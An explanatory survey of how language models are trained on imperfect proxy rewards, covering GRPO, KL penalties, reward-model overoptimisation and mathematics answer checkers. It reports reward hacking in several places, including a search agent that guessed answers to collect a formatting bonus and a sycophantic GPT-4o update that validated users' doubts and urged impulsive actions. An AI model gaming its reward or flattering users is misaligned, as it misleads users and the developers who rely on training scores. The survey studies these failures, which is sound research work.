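# Imperfect proxy rewards in language model training and what makes a proxy good

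## Proxy rewards and how a language model is trained on them

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. After pretraining, the model may well respond to a question with more questions, because documents often continue that way. Developers therefore train it further, which they call post-training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, the model usually imitates example answers first, then trains on comparisons between answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

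The score is almost always a substitute for something else, and researchers call it a proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Researchers want to know which of a proxy's mistakes matter once a model trains on it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines the following terms. The *policy* $\pi$ is the language model being trained, which gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y|x)$ for a prompt $x$. The *initial policy* is the model just before reinforcement learning starts. The *ground truth reward* $r_G(x,y)$ is the number that would express exactly what the developer wants, and the *proxy reward* $r_P(x,y)$ is the number used in training. A *reward error* is a prompt and output for which the two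 rewards differ. The *expected rewards* $V_G(\pi)$ and $V_P(\pi)$ are the averages of $r_G$ and $r_P$ over prompts and the policy's outputs. Training raises $V_P$, and the developer hopes that $V_G$ rises too.

The obstacle to training on $r_G$ itself depends on the task. For open-ended conversation, nobody knows how to write $r_G$ down. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people's preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. For a computer program, the ground truth is easy to state (the right result on every permitted input), but there are usually far too many inputs to try. In mathematics, the designer must first decide whether the goal is correct answers or valid reasoning. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*,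 a correct answer reached through flawed steps is fine for the first goal but an error for the second. An expert could then judge each solution by reading it, but not at the pace of training. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score 4,096 outputs in every round of their reasoning stage.

Many proxies only accept or reject an output. A *verifier* is whatever makes that decision, such as an answer checker, a test suite or a judging model. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects.

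Theorems about *reward hacking* need a narrow definition, in which training raises $V_P$ while $V_G$ falls. Wang and colleagues use nearly this definition. Rogero uses a broader one that includes any unintended and undesirable strategy that scores well. A policy that cheats on one prompt in twenty while improving on the other nineteen is reward hacking under the broad definition, but may not be under the narrow one.

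### One step of training

Reinforcement learning of language models mostly relies on policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that score above average and lower that of the rest. A common one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For one prompt, a step goes like this:

1. The current policy produces a group of $G$ outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a recent model from NVIDIA, used 16.
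2. The proxy gives each output a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. A gradient update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with negative advantage, more strongly the larger the number.

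Every token (word fragment) in an output receives the same advantage, so a bad step in an accepted solution is reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

The subtraction has a mathematical justification. For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected proxy reward is

$$\nabla V_P = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r_P(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the output. Taking $b$ to be the average reward leaves the expected direction alone and makes the estimate from a few samples much less noisy. It also means that only differences within a prompt count. Add ten points to every output's score and nothing changes.

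Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division inflates advantages for prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right, because their rewards have little spread. Chang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a web-search agent with a noisy judge. When one output in a group of 16 scored above the rest, its advantage was 3.75 whether it led by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit, so grading noise counted as much as a real solution. In two runs that differed only in the division, the run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation (55.8 to 64.8 over the run, against 49.7 to 58.7). *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also drops the division.

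The full objective adds two brakes. In the form that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses, with whole outputs in place of single tokens, GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $w_i$ is the output's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing $w_i$ further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, which keeps one batch of samples from moving the policy too far. The last term is the *KL penalty*. It charges the policy for its distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the initial one, and measures that distance by the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's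 own outputs. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the usual reasons for it, which are to prevent reward hacking and to keep the language fluent.

What the penalty can do about a reward error is easiest to see without the sampling machinery. The policy that maximises $V_P(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is

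$$\pi^*(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r_P(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of an accepted output against a rejected one rise by a factor of about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The odds between two accepted outputs stay the same as under the reference policy, even if one is a false positive. The penalty therefore limits the total probability that false positives can take from rejected outputs, but it does not distinguish false positives from correct answers.

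Developers disagree on whether they need the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. *Olmo 3* has no KL term and reports that removing it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Chang and colleagues set the coefficient to zero for reasoning but kept it at 0.001 for the search agent. Without the penalty, the search agent's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12. Mroueh cites a 2024 experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which weak KL penalties let the policy hack rewards for checkable constraints. Training successfully without the penalty on one mixture of rewards is weak evidence that it can be dropped for another.

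### A group of four

Take a prompt and four outputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, of which only $a$ is right. A correct verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.43$, so $a$ gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43\approx1.73$ and each of the others gets $-0.58$. Mroueh gives the general formula: if a share $p$ of the group passes, each pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. (Implementations that compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ get 1.5 and $-0.5$ here.)

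Now let the verifier make mistakes.

| Verifier | Rewards | $a$ (right) | $b$ (wrong) | $c$, $d$ (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| False positive on $b$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| False negative on $a$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both errors | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A single false positive on $b$ reverses its update, so training reinforces this wrong output as strongly as the right one, $a$. It also shrinks the update on $a$ by more than two fifths. A single false negative on $a$ removes the group's update entirely. False positives do the most harm on hard prompts. If all four outputs are wrong, a correct verifier produces no update, but one false positive gives a wrong output the full 1.73.

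Repeated training compounds the effect of a verifier's false positives. Mroueh proved, for an idealised version of GRPO, that the probability of the verifier accepting an output converges to a higher value than under the reference policy. The proof holds for any 0/1 reward, so, as Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including those false positives.

Suppose the policy can produce only these four outputs and starts with probability 0.25 on each. With the false positive on $b$, training drives the probabilities of $c$ and $d$ to zero. If those of $a$ and $b$ rise equally, each ends at 0.5, so $V_G$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then plateaus. This is not reward hacking, because the ground truth reward never fell. Suppose instead that the proxy gives graded scores, with 0.9 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The policy that maximises this proxy always produces $b$, so $V_G$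 is zero. Ranking the wrong output slightly above the right one therefore leaves $V_G$ lower than accepting both equally.

### Where developers use proxies

Current training recipes often use four kinds of proxy, for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. *Olmo 3* mixes all four in a single stage of reinforcement learning, with about 100,000 prompts, while Chang and colleagues train on the four one after another.

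**Human preferences.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on comparisons between outputs scores open-ended answers. The score reflects how much an answer resembles those that people (or an AI judge) preferred. It tracks whether the answer is true only to the extent that truth influenced those preferences. Wang and colleagues describe how an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can earn reward by itself. *Olmo 3* uses a similar method in its reinforcement learning stage, where a second language model grades each chat answer between 0 and 1.

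For mathematics problems, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer, but does not check the steps in between. The comparison can also fail, since a checker that matches strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Mathematics, code and checkable instructions make up most of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

**Code.** The verifier runs the program against unit tests, each of which is either an input paired with its expected result or a short assertion about what a function returns. Chang and colleagues select at most 50 tests per problem and give a reward of 1 only if the program passes them all, without checking its behaviour on any other input.

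**Instruction following.** Small functions check whether an output meets constraints in the prompt, such as three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" used exactly once. An output can meet all of these and still be useless to the user. Chang and colleagues use a judging model for conditions that no function can test, such as respecting an allergy the user mentioned several turns earlier.

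Some of these proxies are easier to exploit than others, so Chang and colleagues train on mathematics and code first and on the learned reward model last. This order is meant to reduce the time the policy spends under the score most open to gaming. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes another NVIDIA model, also puts RLHF after the verifiable rewards. Ordering the stages this way does not make any individual reward safe. In their search stage, Chang and colleagues at first gave a bonus for putting the final answer in the required box. The policy learned to collect it by guessing without searching, so they removed the bonus.

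### Two things "a good proxy" can mean

One way to judge a proxy is by whether maximising it also maximises the true reward. Only errors among the highest-scoring outputs count in this test, and the initial policy matters little unless a KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. The graded proxy that ranked $b$ above $a$ fails the test, although it misordered only one pair.

How quickly training on the proxy raises the ground truth reward depends heavily on which outputs the policy currently produces. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. Without the division by the standard deviation, it also learns slowly when the scores barely differ, as they do when the reward variance (the spread of scores over the policy's likely outputs) is low. Chang and colleagues therefore discard reasoning prompts that the policy solves more than 80 per cent of the time or never solves.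 Shang and colleagues add that a reward error too mild to cause reward hacking can still slow the rise of the ground truth reward.

A proxy reward can be accurate and still fail to teach a model the task. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only outputs that contained it, a check with almost no room for error. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time, learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time, never learned the task. They also tried a graded reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate an output from the quotation. This reward gives partial credit to wrong outputs, so it makes far more errors than the first, but the quotation still earns the highest reward. Clay and colleagues conclude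 that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour that it had almost no chance of producing at the start.

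## Reward models learned from human preferences

To build a reward model, developers sample pairs of outputs for the same prompt and ask a rater (a person or another AI model) which output is better. They then train a model to score outputs so that those the raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with an added final layer that returns a single number.

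### From comparisons to a score

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use in *RewardBench 2*, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r_P(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_P(x,y_1)}+e^{r_P(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_P(x,y_1)-r_P(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

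$$\log\big(1+e^{\,r_P(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r_P(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\big)$$

This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice.

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B, but the half-trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. Under the formula, the probability of the rater's choice is $1/(1+e^{0.8})\approx0.31$, so the loss is about 1.17. The gradient pushes A's score up and B's down, each with a strength of $1-0.31=0.69$. If later updates swap the two scores, the probability rises to 0.69, the loss falls to 0.37 and the push weakens to 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

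### What the score leaves out

Raters often disagree. If 70 out of 100 prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest at a score gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, whether the raters fell into two camps or all found the choice close. How strongly the policy then favours A depends on the KL penalty. If the policy starts with equal odds, the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A when $\beta=1$, which happens to match the raters' split. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never produces B, even though 30 of the 100 raters preferred it.

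*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models choose between answers when the better answer depends on who is asking. In each of its 2,830 pairs, the preferred answer meets criteria specific to the user and the rejected answer avoids them. Human raters gave both types of answer high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness (at least 4.3 out of 5 on average), but the rejected answers averaged about 1.5 on the user's criteria. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly 75.94 per cent of the time in its best subject area, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general quality, which may explain some of the model's accuracy.

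In the main comparison, the models had no information about the user, so they were unlikely to be very accurate. But adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when Ma and colleagues first had a second model turn those questions into explicit criteria.

Raters also make mistakes, but random ones partly cancel out over many comparisons, which limits the damage. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, reversing 33.6 per cent of 300,000 comparisons. The reward models still improved with more data, along much the same curve as with clean labels.

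Averaging many ratings does not remove mistakes that the raters share. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. More ratings of the same kind would have repeated the raters' mistake.

A comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One answer consoles the user and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the physiology of anxiety in a dense paragraph. A rater who prefers the first probably does so for its sympathy, but a reward model that learns to favour bulleted lists fits this pair equally well. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive the compression of many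 criteria into one number. Adding a list is also much easier for a policy than giving better advice, so the policy tends to learn to add lists first.

The last loss comes from the choice of outputs for raters to compare. Raters compare outputs from an earlier policy, and training then moves the policy towards outputs that nobody compared. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better among the training pairs, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers so long that extra words no longer improve them, but its score keeps rising.

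### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring how far one can optimise a policy before this happens would require new human ratings at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by replacing the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treating its scores as the ground truth reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

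They did this with PPO (proximal policy optimization) and with best-of-$n$ sampling. PPO is a policy gradient method older than GRPO, and they mostly used it without a KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ sampling does not train the policy. It produces $n$ outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL distance from the initial policy is then $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{init}})}$ and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

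$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it cannot be right for very small $d$. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation, which is reward hacking in the narrow sense. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

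Random noise in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then the expected true reward of an output rises in a straight line with its proxy score, with slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. Optimising harder against such a proxy is wasteful but never harmful. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to outputs outside the range of the training pairs. They inferred this from the curves and did not test the cause separately.

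Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores declined less. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not help. A larger policy (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, so it offered no benefit over stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

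Collecting fresh comparisons along the way looks more promising on paper. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrains the reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula gives

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The extra term is the gain from retraining. It relies on the assumptions that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage and that distances are additive, neither of which the experiment tested.

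### Later work on overoptimisation

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit, but they show the same rise and fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length does not fully explain the decline.

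Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple model, in which the true rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy stays within KL distance $K$ of the initial policy and $M$ comparisons are the only information about the rewards, its gain in expected true reward is at most

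$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given output is a candidate answer to the prompt.

The limit from $K$ explains the square root in the earlier curves. For any $t>0$, a policy at distance $K$ can gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ comes from the number of outputs compared, which is at most $2M$. About $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the largest of that many normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 per cent.

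They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ sampling gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57 per cent. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The experiment only selected and reweighted outputs from a fixed model, without using human raters or training a policy.

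The law suggests that developers should let $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$, since increasing it further gains nothing. It does not predict that the true reward will fall, because the proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Its errors average out, so optimizing harder never lowers the expected true reward. For the true reward to fall as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the reward model must overrate some outputs by more than its data justify.

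### Two cases from ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and the company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

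OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A test that uses the same kind of rating as the reward is likely to share the reward's errors. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment.

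OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, from GPT-5.1 on, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the source was a reward signal for training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. The habit lasted partly because one goblin in an answer does no harm, so no evaluation score dropped to reveal it. OpenAI has since removed the reward.

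### Grading a reward model

The usual measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as the proportion of output pairs that the model ranks correctly. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Developers want such a measure to predict how good a policy trained on the reward model will be, but within months there were doubts about whether it does.

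Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Their evidence is limited because they trained only small T5 language models on a single question-answering dataset. They also measured the results with three further reward models that were barely more accurate than the best ones under test, scoring 70, 78 and 71 per cent on the three tasks against 69, 77 and 70 per cent. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used a different method and found a similar pattern among the top reward models, where higher RewardBench scores went with worse performance after RLHF.

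Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench and to better predict how well reward models perform in use. It has 1,865 prompts, and about 70 per cent are unpublished questions from real users, which reward models are unlikely to have trained on. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, and random guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

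Scores on the new benchmark predict how well reward models perform in best-of-$n$ sampling. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from one policy on seven sets of tasks and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best output. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

The results differed for reinforcement learning, which was tested with only 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores were associated with weaker policies. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy started from the same model and were trained on similar prompts. When these conditions were not met, even some of the top-scoring reward models gave poor results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of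 downloading the top-scoring reward model.

The two uses may well differ because best-of-$n$ needs only the right order among a few outputs of an unchanged policy. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which ranking accuracy ignores, and it moves the policy towards outputs that the benchmark does not contain. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) propose checking the gaps as well, by measuring calibration. If a calibrated reward model gives one output a 70 per cent chance of being preferred to another, such outputs are preferred 70 per cent of the time. They found that calibration correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with benchmark accuracy, and left its effect on training to future work.

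Most other evidence on this question comes from very few reward models. Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark predicts later performance better than earlier benchmarks do, with rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-$n$ and 0.37 for PPO. Both figures come from six reward models and a policy of half a billion parameters. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

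Lai and colleagues studied judging models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. They began with two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the first policy kept improving on outside tests while the second one collapsed. The judges' written reasons offered an explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B for 40 per cent. (Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, assessed the reasons against reference explanations.)

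Lai and colleagues then defined a stricter grade, the share of pairs on which the judge makes the right choice for the right reason. On HelpSteer3, this grade correlated 0.947 with the later performance of the trained policies, while plain accuracy correlated 0.366. This difference is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only seven judges, six of them versions of two Qwen3 models. Their accuracies also varied little, all lying between 72.9 and 76.3 per cent. RRM-32B strongly affects the result too. Without it, the listed scores for the other six judges give a correlation of 0.90 for the stricter grade and 0.81 for plain accuracy. The comparison of two judges with equal accuracy and opposite outcomes is still striking, but it is a single case.

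Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways. When they rewarded it for correct choices alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. When they rewarded it only if both the choice and the reasons were right, that share fell to 29.2 per cent and accuracy reached 76.3 per cent. A policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the first judge and 59.1 for one trained with the original Qwen3-14B as judge.

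## Answer checkers for mathematics

When a mathematics problem has a single right answer, developers can use an answer checker instead of a model of human preferences. A checker made of hand-written rules rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. Developers can recover some of those by using a language model to recheck rejected answers, but the policy can then learn to exploit that model's errors.

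### From an output to a verdict

Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and the policy correctly answers 0.5. A rule-based checker grades the answer in three steps, and the policy can lose its reward at any of them.

1. The checker extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the prompt asked for. If the policy wrote 0.5 in an ordinary sentence, the checker may find nothing, or pick up some other number from the working. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction step alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.
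2. It normalises the answer by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces and typesetting commands. This step often misses something. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that Math-Verify, a widely used checker from the company Hugging Face, rejected the fraction one half when a full stop followed it.
3. It tests the result against the reference. Matching strings fails here, so better checkers convert both answers to numbers, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. When Xin exchanged fractions and decimals, a string-based checker rejected 25.4 per cent of the rewritten answers.

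Comparing numbers requires a tolerance, since 0.33333 should count as 1/3, but the tolerance also allows some wrong answers. One checker that Xin tested accepted anything within one part in 10,000 of the reference. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. A policy would gain little by exploiting this, because its answer must already be close to the correct one.

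None of the three steps examines the reasoning, so a policy that "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes earns the full reward for its correct answer, 1/4. Crossing out both threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A checker therefore penalises a bad method only when it produces a wrong answer, and it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a correct derivation.

### How often rules reject correct answers

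In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common rule-based checkers on answers from an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

The checkers' precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) was at least 0.99 on every dataset. Their recall (the share of right answers that they accepted) averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the checker. The lowest recall on any mathematics dataset was 0.78, for a checker that mostly matches strings. In one case, a right answer was rejected because the policy wrote 45° and the reference was π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex problems that only those models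 solve. On general-science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Out of 226,000, two language models agreed that 87,000, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5 per cent figure is compatible with a recall of about 0.9, because the share of rejections that are mistakes grows as the policy improves. If a policy solves 85 problems out of 100 and the checker's recall is 0.9, the checker rejects 8.5 right answers along with 15 wrong ones, so 36 per cent of its rejections are mistakes.

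The checker most often rejected right answers because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. The next most common cause was formatting and notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. These errors did the most harm on hard problems. At one point early in training, the checker accepted none of the eight samples for half of the prompts, while the language models accepted none for only 35 per cent. In the other 15 per cent of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, as in the group of four where the checker rejected the only right output.

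A checker's accuracy also depends heavily on how a developer sets it up. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. Two of the four were configurations of the same program, Math-Verify, which accepted 79.9 per cent with its default settings and 53.8 per cent when set to read plain expressions. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures under the default settings, and those failures should be easy to fix.

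These four rates are not strictly comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the answer forms it is meant to handle. They also don't predict how many right answers a checker will reject in a training run, because real policies don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions.

The reference answer can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4 per cent were right but had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. When the reference is wrong, the checker makes both kinds of error, rejecting the right answer and accepting the wrong one that matches the reference. Huang and colleagues' precision figures do not count these errors, since they measure agreement with the reference. Comparing answers to the reference more accurately does not help either,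 and the only remedy Gupta and Joshi found was to verify the references again.

### Judging models as checkers

A language model used as a checker can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without a special rule. It receives the reference answer and the policy's answer, often with the question, and returns a verdict. Some models write out their reasoning first.

Judging models are usually more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared the two in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using VerifyBench, a test set with human labels. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 94 per cent of the answers, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 89 per cent, and the rule-based Math-Verify on 67 per cent. But judging models tend to make the more dangerous mistake of accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one judging model had a false positive rate of 33.6 per cent on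 500 problems from MATH, while a rule-based checker had no false positives.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using Math-Verify as the first checker. A judging model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected. The policy trained with both checkers averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for Math-Verify alone.

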